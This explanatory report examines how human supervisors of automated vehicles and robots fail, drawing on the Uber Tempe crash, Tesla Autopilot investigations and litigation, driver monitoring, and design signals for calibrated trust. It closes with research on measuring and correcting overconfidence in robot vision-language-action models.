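The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected the woman in good time, but the software kept reclassifying her. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement, so it never worked out that she was crossing. It could recognise pedestrians, but its designers had not programmed it to consider that one might cross away from a crosswalk. Uber had trained its human operators for such crossings, using motorised dummies on a closed course. The company had foreseen the hazard and was relying on the operator to deal with it.

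Uber deliberately added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. When avoiding a collision seemed to require braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) or a rapid build-up of braking, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the wait began. If braking within the permitted limits could still prevent the crash after that second, the car would brake. If not, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, since Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to make a crash less severe.

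Removing the delay alone would probably have changed little. The software could increase its braking by only 5 m/s² each second, so in the remaining 1.2 seconds the car could have slowed by about ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 m/s, or 8 mph. It would have struck her at roughly 35 mph instead of 39. The software lost far more time in the 4.4 seconds between first detecting her and identifying an emergency.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, but Uber had it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movement. Its factory system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Those simulations assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. However, a track test by Thatcham Research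 in Britain also found that the standard car either avoided a dummy or slowed down significantly.

### The operator and the company

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put the phone, including one stretch of 26.5 seconds on the same section of road a lap earlier. According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond, and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The board named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency.

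The operator knew that watching television at work was against the rules, but her lapse may also reflect the limits of human attention. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, had never received a reprimand and had won an award for her performance a few months earlier. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber's managers reviewed video from the cars and found 18 operators using phones. They retrained nine and dismissed nine. The true number was probably higher, since managers rarely checked, and usually did so only after someone had reported a colleague.

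Uber had also made the operator's job harder. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people, one watching the road and the other recording unusual events on a laptop. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both tasks to one person, which let it put more cars on the road. It had no safety division, and its head of operations doubled as safety manager despite having no background in safety management. The board found that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency contributed to the crash. So did Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the actions of the pedestrian, who had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood.

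Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car. By then its engineers had moved their radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. The conflict between the two systems was therefore fixable, but before the crash Uber had chosen to switch off Volvo's braking and rely on the operator.

### The Autopilot investigation

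Uber's operator was a trained employee with a camera pointed at her. Tesla's Autopilot gives ordinary customers a similar job. It keeps the car at a set speed and following distance and steers within the lane, while the driver must supervise it constantly. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation in August 2021 after a series of crashes, as its *PE21-020 Upgrade to EA22-002 Detailed Summary* recounts. In June 2022 it widened the investigation to examine whether Autopilot was undermining drivers' supervision.

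For NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), investigators examined 956 crashes and excluded 489 because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash was otherwise unrelated. Of the remaining 467 crashes, 211 were frontal collisions that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or make less severe. In 111, the car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering, and in 145 it left a slippery road. At least 13 fatal crashes, which killed 14 people, involved apparent misuse that Tesla could have foreseen. Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths* adds that in 78 incidents drivers had at least five seconds to react but neither braked nor steered to avoid the hazard.

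NHTSA blamed Autopilot's design for encouraging confidence, since the system was easy to switch on and did much of the driving, while doing too little to make sure that drivers were paying attention. The agency described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do.

The findings show how supervision failed in some Autopilot crashes. The frontal collisions are the clearest evidence, since a driver watching the road would often have seen the obstacle. The findings don't show whether Autopilot makes driving more dangerous overall, because they include no crash rate per mile and no comparison with similar cars driven by hand.

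Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen driver warnings and make it clearer whether Autopilot was on. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened another into whether the recall had worked. The outcome of the second investigation does not appear to be public.

A separate investigation into the more advanced system that Tesla now calls Full Self-Driving (Supervised) became more serious in March 2026. AP's *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) describes nine crashes in which the software failed to alert drivers quickly when fog or other poor conditions kept its cameras from detecting hazards. A recall could cover 3.2 million cars. Tesla told the regulator that newer software would have prevented three of the nine crashes. Crashes like these are harder for a driver to prevent than ordinary failures, because the driver has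 to notice without a prompt warning that the cameras are no longer working properly.

### The Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. These details come from 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the trade site Electrek.

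Tesla appealed, and the case was still before the Eleventh Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, in November 2026. Tesla argues that the driver's recklessness caused the crash, not a defect in the car (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The victims' side replies that the jury had enough evidence to find that Autopilot's safety had been misrepresented to McGee and that defects contributed to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

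A manufacturers' association says the verdict punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability gives companies a reason to build safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Designers have to consider foreseeable misuse, and reaching for a phone at the wheel is clearly foreseeable. Whether that makes the maker legally responsible is a separate question, and even the jury placed two-thirds of the responsibility elsewhere.

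### Driver monitoring

Driver-monitoring systems are meant to detect inattention before it becomes dangerous. Some measure slight forces on the steering wheel to check that the driver is holding it, and others use a camera to track the driver's head or eyes. If the driver seems inattentive, the car gives a visual warning, then usually a sound, and may eventually turn off the automation. Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, describes a Tesla version in which drivers who ignore the warnings can "strike out" and lose Autopilot for the rest of the drive.

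Systems that monitor attention don't necessarily keep people attentive. Autopilot had warnings and a lockout, and NHTSA still judged its controls too weak. The agency compared Tesla's system with those of other makers and found it unusually permissive, which is evidence against Tesla's design rather than against monitoring in general. After the Tempe crash, Uber installed a camera that alerted the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. The NTSB said only that this, together with a second operator, "begins to address" the problem, and testing on a slow one-mile loop could not reveal much about how well it worked.

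The Tempe data give some idea of what a camera could have done. The operator began her last glance down six seconds before impact, so an alarm set to sound after three seconds would have gone off three seconds before impact. The NTSB estimated that she needed to be braking fully about two seconds before impact to stop in time. That would have left her about one second to look up, understand what she was seeing and brake. Earlier in the trip, she took three seconds to respond when the software warned her that it was about to hand over control. A car at 45 mph covers about 60 metres in that time.

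The same alarm would have been much more useful earlier. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. A supervisor who received seven alerts in three minutes could have told her to stop the car. A camera seems more useful for detecting a habit of looking away than for preventing a crash during a single glance, but only if somebody acts on what it records.

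Monitoring also measures only a driver's outward behavior. A driver can face the road with both hands on the wheel while thinking about something else, much as the operators Bainbridge described could fill in a log without taking in the numbers. And a camera can't restore a driver's lost skill or show her what the car has gotten wrong.

### Who takes the blame

A supervisor who can't prevent a failure may still take the blame for it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which is built to collapse in a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the operator can bear the moral and legal responsibility for an accident even when they had little real control, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

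The legal aftermath in Tempe followed this pattern. Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The next year a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of probation.

Yet she is an awkward example for Elish's argument, because she could have prevented this death by looking at the road. The argument is stronger when applied to her whole job. Uber asked her to monitor, alone and for hours, software that usually drove competently, and it seldom checked whether she was doing so. Vigilance research suggests few people can stay alert under those conditions. Even if she had been watching the road that night, a colleague's lapse could have coincided with a similar software failure on another night. Replacing a distracted operator with a more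 conscientious one lowers that risk but doesn't change the design.

Others sometimes share the blame with the supervisor. The Benavides jury divided it, and the NTSB, which does not assign legal fault, addressed most of its recommendations to government bodies and the company. A company that expects courts to hold the driver solely responsible has less reason to pay for better monitoring or automatic braking. A driver who expects the company to pay for everything might be less careful, though the risk of being killed is already a strong reason to watch the road.

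### Why keep a person in charge

A weak safeguard can still be worth having. In the earlier example, the improved robot would cause an accident every 1,000 hours with no supervisor, instead of every 1,670 with one. A second supervisor who also caught 40% of errors, independently of the first, would increase this to about 2,780 hours. Two people in the same car are unlikely to be fully independent, since each may relax when the other is there, but they can also stop each other from using their phones.

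People are most useful when they have warning and time to act. Uber's operator was slow for an emergency, but she did take control when the software announced that it was disengaging. People can also deal with events that no designer anticipated. In an earlier Uber incident, an oncoming vehicle crossed into the test car's lane, and the operator steered away from it and hit a parked car instead, which was probably less harmful.

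Bainbridge gives other reasons why people will remain in automated systems. Automating every rare situation can cost more than the product is worth, and the public may not accept a dangerous system with no human in it. European law requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. She advised making the human role one that a person can perform. Automatic systems should fail obviously, so that nobody has to discover the failure. Operators should control the process by hand briefly in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. She suspected that operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training, because they get so little practice at work.

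Some companies are removing the human supervisor altogether. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says the regulator opened an inquiry that day into how Tesla had certified the cars as meeting federal safety standards. Cybercab passengers can't be blamed for failing to brake, but they also have no way to brake when the software is wrong.

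## Can a robot's appearance, name and signals keep trust at the right level?

Some signals can bring people's trust in a robot closer to its real ability. In one of the clearest experiments, people were far better at judging a machine's advice when its tone of voice showed that it might be wrong, while a humanlike face made no detectable difference. Designers have also tried plainer bodies, more accurate names, introductory sessions, movements that are easy to interpret, and apologies. The evidence for these is thinner, and much of it concerns what people said about a robot rather than how they behaved around it.

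Trust in a robot should rise and fall with its ability, so making people trust robots less in general would not solve the problem. Pagliarani and colleagues take two tests of this from earlier work by Lee and See. *Resolution* is whether trust changes when ability does. A user with poor resolution trusts a robot equally whether it succeeds at 60% or 90% of its grasps. *Specificity* is whether trust is limited to the function the robot has performed well. A user with poor specificity sees a robot pick up cups reliably and assumes that it will also hand them over safely.

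A questionnaire can provide at most a hint that people trust a system too much. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) treat the answer "I trust it completely" as a possible sign of overtrust. They surveyed 938 people about facial recognition and payment systems, not robots, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how far such attitudes carry over into behaviour. Complete trust is also not a serious mistake if a system rarely fails.

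### A plainer, less humanlike body

Pagliarani and colleagues say films and novels have taught people to read large eyes as kindness and an armoured humanoid as competence. They also cite evidence that cuteness makes a robot's face seem more trustworthy. The roboticist Rodney Brooks says a robot that looks more capable than it is violates its "appearance promise". A plainer body should lead people to expect less of a robot.

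Reviews disagree about how much humanlike design affects trust. *Talking body* cites a meta-analysis of 78 studies and about 6,000 participants that found a medium-sized positive effect on perceived trust. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, found mixed results, with several experiments showing no effect or an effect only under certain conditions. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (Carter, Loft and Visser, 2023) concluded from earlier work that the effect is inconsistent, often small and usually limited to what people say about their trust.

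| Comparison | What people said | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Six levels of facial realism in an investment game | Preferred the more realistic faces | Entrusted no more money to them |
| Bomb-disposal robot, pothole-spotting drone or industrial robot, with and without human features | Not given in the review | No difference in attention or reliance |
| Humanoid or text-only machine giving advice in a simulated drone strike | Rated both about equally intelligent | Reversed their answer in 67.9% of disagreements with the humanoid, 65.1% with the machine |
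| Picture of a robot with and without a face | 20 of the 37 who had trusted the plain robot became unsure or distrustful | Not measured |

The first two comparisons come from Carter and colleagues' review. The last comes from *Human-robot interaction*, a survey in which the face also won over about half of the people who had been unsure about the plain robot. A face can therefore raise or lower people's stated trust in a robot.

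The drone comparison is the most useful for safety because it measured decisions. Holbrook and colleagues divided 423 people in the online version of their experiment among an animated humanoid, a camera-equipped machine that spoke the same lines, and the same machine giving its opinion only in a text box. People deferred to the talking machine in 68.9% of disagreements, about as often as to the humanoid, so conversation seems to have mattered more than a body. But they also deferred to the text-only machine in almost two-thirds of disagreements. Replacing the humanoid with it would have prevented only about three of every 68 reversals.

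A robot's appearance may matter more in other settings. *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation* cites an experiment by Natarajan and Gombolay in which a robot's behaviour and human likeness helped predict trust and compliance. Holbrook and colleagues suspect that a humanlike body would be more persuasive in social tasks, such as judging someone's intentions, than in classifying images.

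People also humanise robots that don't look human. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) reports that people expected more humanlike explanations from a household robot that looked more human. But for every design, between two-thirds and three-quarters of the explanations they expected were humanlike. Telling participants that the robot worked autonomously and could explain itself may have been enough to make them humanise it. A plainer body removes one source of false expectations, but a designer should expect only a modest change in people's behaviour.

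### Names and advertising

A product's name reaches people who never open the manual, including passengers and anyone who borrows the car. The best-documented dispute over such a name concerns Tesla's "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", two sets of driver-assistance features that require constant supervision. From May 2021, Tesla also advertised that the system could make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

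California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, filed accusations against Tesla in November 2023. Two years later a judge concluded that Tesla's names for its driver-assistance features were misleading and broke state law, and proposed suspending the company's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV adopted the findings on 16 December 2025, but it permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would begin (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025).

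Tesla complied. It had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed on 17 February that the company had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences. But on 13 February Tesla had sued to overturn the decision. Creative Bloq's *Tesla insists it isn't guilty of false advertising* reports that the DMV said it would defend the ruling. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

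Tesla argues that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing "clear and repeated statements" that the features did not make the car autonomous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026). The DMV argues that the marketing led to dangerous over-reliance. Tesla is right that a name is only part of what a customer learns, but a disclaimer is a weak remedy when the name and the sales copy suggest the opposite. In the drone experiment, the robots' warnings that they could make mistakes had little apparent effect.

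The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has broken up a class action by buyers of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving". Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* says the court found no proof that all the buyers had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware. The ruling doesn't settle whether the names mislead.

The DMV's announcements cite no measurements of drivers' attention, so the case shows that regulators judged the names misleading, but not how much the names changed driving. Comparing crashes before and after the name change wouldn't isolate its effect either, because the product changed at the same time. Carscoops' *Tesla complied with California regulators then sued them anyway* (2026) reports that Tesla discontinued the Autopilot feature itself in the United States and Canada. Still, an accurate name costs a company almost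 nothing, so it is worth using even if the size of its effect is unknown.

### First sessions that show where the robot fails

Drivers of partly automated cars mostly learn what their cars can't do by watching them fail during the first few drives. Pagliarani and colleagues propose "capability onboarding" instead, in which new users experience the robot's limits in a structured session before using it unsupervised. For example, a home robot might drop a wet glass into a padded tray or stop short of a glass door it can't see.

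Somebody has to stage these failures, because buyers are unlikely to see them by chance. If a robot fails once in 100 tasks, a buyer who watches 20 ordinary demonstrations has an 82% chance of seeing no failures. But staging can also make buyers trust the robot too little, since someone who has just watched five failures in ten minutes may think it useless. Buyers therefore need to learn during the session how often each failure happens, as well as what it looks like.

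Earlier work suggests that people react better to a robot introduced with low expectations than to one that has been oversold. But that work concerns disappointment, and no long-term trial yet shows that onboarding prevents injuries. A user's knowledge also goes out of date, because a software update may improve the robot, or its joints may wear while its owner grows more confident with each uneventful week. Pagliarani and colleagues consider the user who overtrusts a robot after many routine handovers to be the most important case, and single-session experiments cannot detect this overtrust.

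### Displays of uncertainty

A robot can also signal doubt when it matters. Carter and colleagues tested this with 93 students, who identified 96 ships through a simulated periscope with advice from a system called SAM. SAM was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog. Students could accept its answer or enter their own, and they immediately learned whether they were correct.

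SAM appeared as a humanoid to some students and as a camera lens to others. Its voice was monotone, randomly varied in pitch, or informative. The informative voice fell in pitch when an answer was right and rose, as in a question, on any part that was wrong.

The researchers measured how well students separated right advice from wrong with the score d′ = z(H) − z(F). H is the share of right answers a student accepted, F is the share of wrong answers the student accepted, and z converts each share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A student who accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate would score zero.

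Students who heard the informative voice averaged 4.54, compared with 2.16 for the random tones and 2.06 for the monotone. If both kinds of mistake are equally common, a student who scores 2.1 accepts about 85% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones, while a student who scores 4.5 accepts about 99% and 1%. Only the students who heard the informative voice clearly improved with practice. Scores were similar for the humanoid and the lens, but this was a weak test of appearance because the two got about the same ratings for humanlikeness from students who saw only one of them.

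The voice marked every error and never raised a false alarm, which no real robot's voice could do. Students had also practised until they could recognise the tones. The experiment therefore shows only that people can use an excellent signal if they have one. Carter and colleagues also describe a driving experiment in which a shrugging cartoon figure signalled a semi-automated car's uncertainty. Drivers who saw the figure relied on the car more appropriately and responded faster than those who didn't.

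Making an imperfect warning signal more sensitive reduces missed failures but increases false alarms. Suppose a robot fails in 10 of 1,000 tasks. A sensitive warning catches nine of those failures but also sounds in 10% of the 990 successful tasks, so only nine of its 108 warnings, or one in 12, are real. People who have checked the robot a dozen times for each real fault have some reason to stop checking. A stricter warning might catch only six failures and sound falsely about ten times. More than a third of its warnings would be real, but it would miss four failures. The better choice depends on how much harm the missed failures would do to people and on how well the robot can estimate its own uncertainty.

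Designers can also make people think before they defer to the robot. Holbrook and colleagues cite a meal-planning experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust, and suggest requiring a period of deliberation or giving advice only on request. But their own participants had committed to an answer before hearing the robot, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed, so a brief first judgement is probably not enough.

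### Explanations that persuade without informing

Explaining a robot's decision can raise people's trust without helping them judge whether the decision is right. Suppose people accept 70% of a robot's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, and a fluent explanation raises these figures to 85% and 60%. Their d′, a measure of how well they tell right answers from wrong ones, remains about 0.78. If the robot is right half the time, the share of answers they correctly accept or reject falls from 65% to 62.5%.

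How a robot speaks can affect trust in the same way as what it says. *Talking body* cites an experiment in which a "smiling voice" increased trust in an agent and kept it high despite evidence that the agent was untrustworthy. In Carter and colleagues' study, students' stated trust had a correlation of 0.57 with their skill at telling right advice from wrong when they heard the informative voice, but no correlation when they heard random tones. A designer who tests an explanation only by asking whether people trust the robot more could therefore approve one that makes them worse at using the robot. The explanation needs to be noticeably different when the robot is likely to be wrong.

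### Movement that reveals intention

A person next to a robot arm needs to know where the arm is going. Pagliarani and colleagues distinguish *predictable* motion, which matches what someone expects when they already know the goal, from *legible* motion, which reveals the goal to someone who doesn't know it.

A robot arm carrying a cup towards a hospital patient may either hand it over or set it on a nearby table. If the patient knows the arm will hand her the cup, she expects a smooth, direct path to her hand, so that path is predictable. But the routes to her hand and to the table may look the same at first. An arm that swings wide towards her early on is more legible, because she can tell sooner that she should reach for the cup. It is also less predictable, since she wouldn't have expected the detour.

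Mathematically, legibility is the average probability that an observer assigns to the robot's true goal during a movement, with earlier moments weighted more heavily. Suppose the patient assigns a 50% probability to a handover during the first half of the direct path and 90% during the second. If the first half counts double, the legibility score is (2 × 0.5 + 0.9)/3, or 0.63. If the wide swing raises her probabilities to 80% and 95%, the score is 0.85. Predictability is the average log-probability, per step, of the path the robot took, given the goal and what people expect.

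Legible motion, which lets people guess a robot's goal early, can prevent collisions caused by misunderstanding, such as when a patient reaches across the robot arm's path. But it doesn't show whether the robot's grip will hold. To convey that, a robot would need motion that expresses inability, such as visibly straining at a load and then putting it down. Exaggerated motion can also be unsafe, since a fast approach at close range can startle people. To test a movement, designers should record how early people guess the goal and whether they flinch, as well as whether they like it.

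### What a robot does after an error

A robot that apologises can regain some trust. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, a four-legged robot that had failed showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. This won back 44% of the lost trust in a delivery task and 38% in an information-gathering task. These results come mostly from questionnaires completed by 30 participants, whose ratings of the robot's communication accounted for most of the recovery.

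Regaining people's trust with an apology is a safety problem if the robot is still as likely to fail as before. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment in which people found a robot more trustworthy when it made an obvious error and reacted with humanlike emotion than when it made no error and stayed neutral. The proposed explanation was that the reaction made the robot seem aware of its situation. A maker could therefore use apologies or emotional reactions to win back trust that people had been right to withdraw.

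An apology is easier to justify when someone has overreacted to a single mistake by a generally reliable robot. Even then, a specific message such as "I can't grip wet glass, so please carry the glasses yourself" would do more to correct the person's belief. If engineers have fixed the fault, the robot can say so and demonstrate the repaired function. Robots can also use the opposite technique, *trust dampening*, in which a robot reminds people of its limits after a run of successes, before anything has gone wrong.

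### Shared signals, and people who never had a lesson

Each maker currently invents its own lights, sounds and gestures, so people who learn one robot's signals must start again with the next. Pagliarani and colleagues propose a shared set of signals for robots' capabilities and limitations, standardised like traffic signals. One signal might mean that a robot can't detect people behind it, and another that its grip may not be secure. They argue that home robots are converging on a style taken from fiction and anime, which conveys warmth and competence but includes no signals for limitations.

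These proposals come from a research agenda, and researchers have yet to test them across different users, tasks and conditions. Pagliarani and colleagues suggest asking people to estimate a robot's limits, such as its success rate or how far it can sense, and subtracting the measured values from their estimates. Testers would report overestimates and underestimates separately, and record in the same session how often people intervene or pull away. Makers may resist signals that reveal a robot's weaknesses, especially if customers prefer robots that seem more capable.

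Bystanders are the strongest reason to want common signals, but they are also the hardest people to reach with them. A hospital visitor or a neighbour's child will not have attended the owner's first session. Common signals could help a visitor who had learned them elsewhere, as drivers can read traffic lights in a strange city. They would do little for a toddler, a blind person if the signal is a light, or anyone facing the other way.

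Machinery safety standards rank information for users below physical protection for much the same reason. Information works only if the person notices it, understands it, remembers it and acts on it in time. If each step succeeds nine times in ten, all four succeed only about 66% of the time. A limit on an arm's force works whether or not anyone has read the manual. Under ISO 12100, designers therefore rely on warnings only for the risks that remain after safer design and guarding. Pagliarani and colleagues likewise present their cues as a complement to mechanical and control safeguards. At the dance in China where a humanoid hit a child in the front row, a wider gap between the robot and the audience would have kept the child out of reach, whatever the audience believed about the robot.

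## How does a robot become too sure of itself, and can it be built to ask for help?

A robot can become overconfident because its software's confidence score often does not measure the chance that the task will succeed. Engineers can correct the score by comparing it with how often the robot has succeeded, and they can program the robot to ask a person for help when the corrected score is low. Both remedies have worked fairly well in tests that resembled the conditions engineers had tuned them for, but less well in unfamiliar conditions, where a robot is most likely to need help.

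### Measuring calibration error

In the earlier example of a robot that was 90% confident in each of a hundred grasps but succeeded in seventy, the gap is 20 percentage points. Most robots report many different levels of confidence, so engineers sort the trials into groups with similar confidence, find the gap in each group and take a weighted average. The result is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE:

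ECE = Σ (n_k / N) × |f_k − y_k|

Here n_k is the number of trials in group k, N is the total number of trials, f_k is the group's average confidence and y_k is its success rate. Suppose the same robot is 60% confident in each of another 100 trials and succeeds in 55. Its ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125, or 12.5 percentage points.

ECE doesn't account for the direction of each gap, so a robot that is 20 points too cautious scores as badly as one that is 20 points too confident, although overconfidence is usually more dangerous. A perfect ECE also doesn't guarantee any warning of failure. A robot that succeeds in 90% of its tasks and reports 90% confidence every time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is no lower before the tasks it fails.

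Researchers therefore also use the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. A lower score is better. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) splits the score into two parts, one for calibration error and one for how well the predictions separate successes from failures. The robot that always reports 90% scores 0.09. If it reported 99% before each success and 20% before each failure, it would score about 0.004. A robot that always reports 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so a score above 0.25 means the robot's stated confidence is worse than no information.

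### Why learned systems become overconfident

Many recent robots run on *vision-language-action models*, neural networks that turn camera images and a written or spoken instruction into robot movements. A common design breaks each movement into parts, such as how far to turn the wrist and whether to close the gripper, and chooses the most probable setting for each part. Engineers train the model on human demonstrations, so a probability of 95% is roughly an estimate of how likely a demonstrator would be to choose that setting, not how likely the robot is to succeed at a task such as putting a cup on a shelf.

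A robot can be overconfident about a whole task even when its probability for each step is accurate. If a task has 20 steps, each step works 99% of the time and any failure ruins the task, the robot will succeed only 82% of the time. The probabilities can also be low for harmless reasons. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues give the example of a robot moving an empty gripper through the air. If the people who demonstrated the task opened and closed the gripper at random during this movement, the model won't give a high probability to either action, although the choice makes no difference to the task.

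The problem is worse in conditions unlike those in training. A network turns its raw scores into probabilities that add up to 100%, and *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) points out that this step discards information about how much evidence lay behind the scores. Raw scores of 10 and 8 for two possible movements become probabilities of 88% and 12%, but so do raw scores of 2 and 0. The lower scores may mean that the training data contained very little like the current scene, yet the reported confidence is the same.

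Training doesn't correct this overconfidence, because it rewards the model for assigning a high probability to what the demonstrators did and includes no examples of situations they never encountered. If no demonstration involved a glass door, training doesn't teach the model to be less confident near one. Hand-written software can have a similar gap. For example, the software in Uber's car in Tempe made no allowance for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk.

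Making a robot more accurate may also make its confidence more reliable. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, recount that influential work in 2017 found modern neural networks poorly calibrated, meaning that their confidence did not match how often they were right. The finding suggested that accuracy came at the expense of calibration. Later work found that more accurate networks are generally better calibrated and easier to correct, but calibration in unfamiliar conditions remained a problem.

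### Tests of vision-language-action models

Zollo and Zemel tested four models (OpenVLA, MolmoAct, UniVLA and NORA) on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as opening a drawer or putting a bowl on a plate. They ran 500 trials for each of 22 combinations of model and task group. They measured the robot's confidence as the average probability of the settings it chose for its first movement. They took this measurement before the robot moved because an early warning gives people the most time to prevent damage.

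OpenVLA succeeded in 88% of trials at putting a single item in a basket, with an expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and success rate, of 0.060. In a group of longer tasks, such as putting both the soup and the tomato sauce in the basket, it succeeded in 53% of trials and its ECE rose to 0.381. If the model was consistently overconfident on the longer tasks, its average confidence was about 91%; if it was consistently underconfident, the average was about 15%. The higher figure is much more plausible, because its average confidence on the single-item tasks must have been between 82% and 94%. OpenVLA therefore seems to have been almost as confident on the longer tasks as on the single-item ones, even though it failed nearly half the time.

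UniVLA was mostly underconfident in one group of trials, where it succeeded 97.2% of the time but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.162. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.028 of that error. The rest must be underconfidence, which would lead a robot to ask for help it didn't need.

Confidence became more reliable as the robot got further into a task, usually until about halfway, and then levelled off or got worse. Late in a run, the robot may have knocked over the bottle it was supposed to put on a rack while the model is still quite certain about its next movement, so someone watching only the model's confidence could miss that the task can no longer succeed.

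Zollo and Zemel tried two simple corrections. One rewords the instruction in 20 ways ("grab the mug" for "pick up the coffee cup") and averages the model's confidence across the wordings. This cut OpenVLA's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.088 to 0.053 in one group of tasks and from 0.060 to 0.036 in another, but made almost no difference to MolmoAct. The other correction adjusts the confidence for each part of a movement separately, since a model may be well calibrated for the gripper but poorly for the wrist. In some cases it reduced ECE by almost 20%.

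All these trials took place in simulation, with models that engineers had already adapted to the same kinds of task. They show that miscalibration occurs even in these favourable conditions, but they don't measure how large it would be in an unfamiliar kitchen.

### Predicting success over a whole task

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues trained a separate program to predict whether the whole task would succeed, instead of adjusting the probabilities of single movements. The program learns from recorded runs, each labelled as a success or a failure.

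Such a predictor is usually trained by comparing every prediction made during a run with the final outcome. *Temporal-difference* training instead compares each prediction with the next one, and only the last prediction with the outcome. If the predictor gives an 80% chance of success just before the robot grips a glass and 50% just after, training pulls the 80% down towards 50%, even if the robot then finishes the task by luck. One lucky run therefore does less to teach the predictor that a poor grip is safe.

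The table gives Brier scores for tasks that the predictors had not seen in training. Both trained predictors read the model's internal state and are based on SAFE, an existing failure detector.

| Model and setting | Average action probability | Predictor, usual training | Predictor, temporal-difference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.364 | 0.255 | 0.218 |
| UniVLA, simulation | 0.532 | 0.162 | 0.100 |
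| π0-FAST, simulation | 0.218 | 0.148 | 0.163 |
| OpenVLA, real WidowX arm | 0.282 | 0.213 | 0.153 |
| π0-FAST, real Franka arm | 0.294 | 0.288 | 0.215 |

Temporal-difference training gave the better score in four of the five settings. The untrained measure, the average probability of the robot's movements, scored worse than a constant 50% in four of them. Half the runs in the Franka arm's data set were failures, so a constant 50% would have scored 0.25 there. The best result for that arm, the new predictor's 0.215, was only slightly better. On tasks it had seen in training, the predictor scored 0.150.

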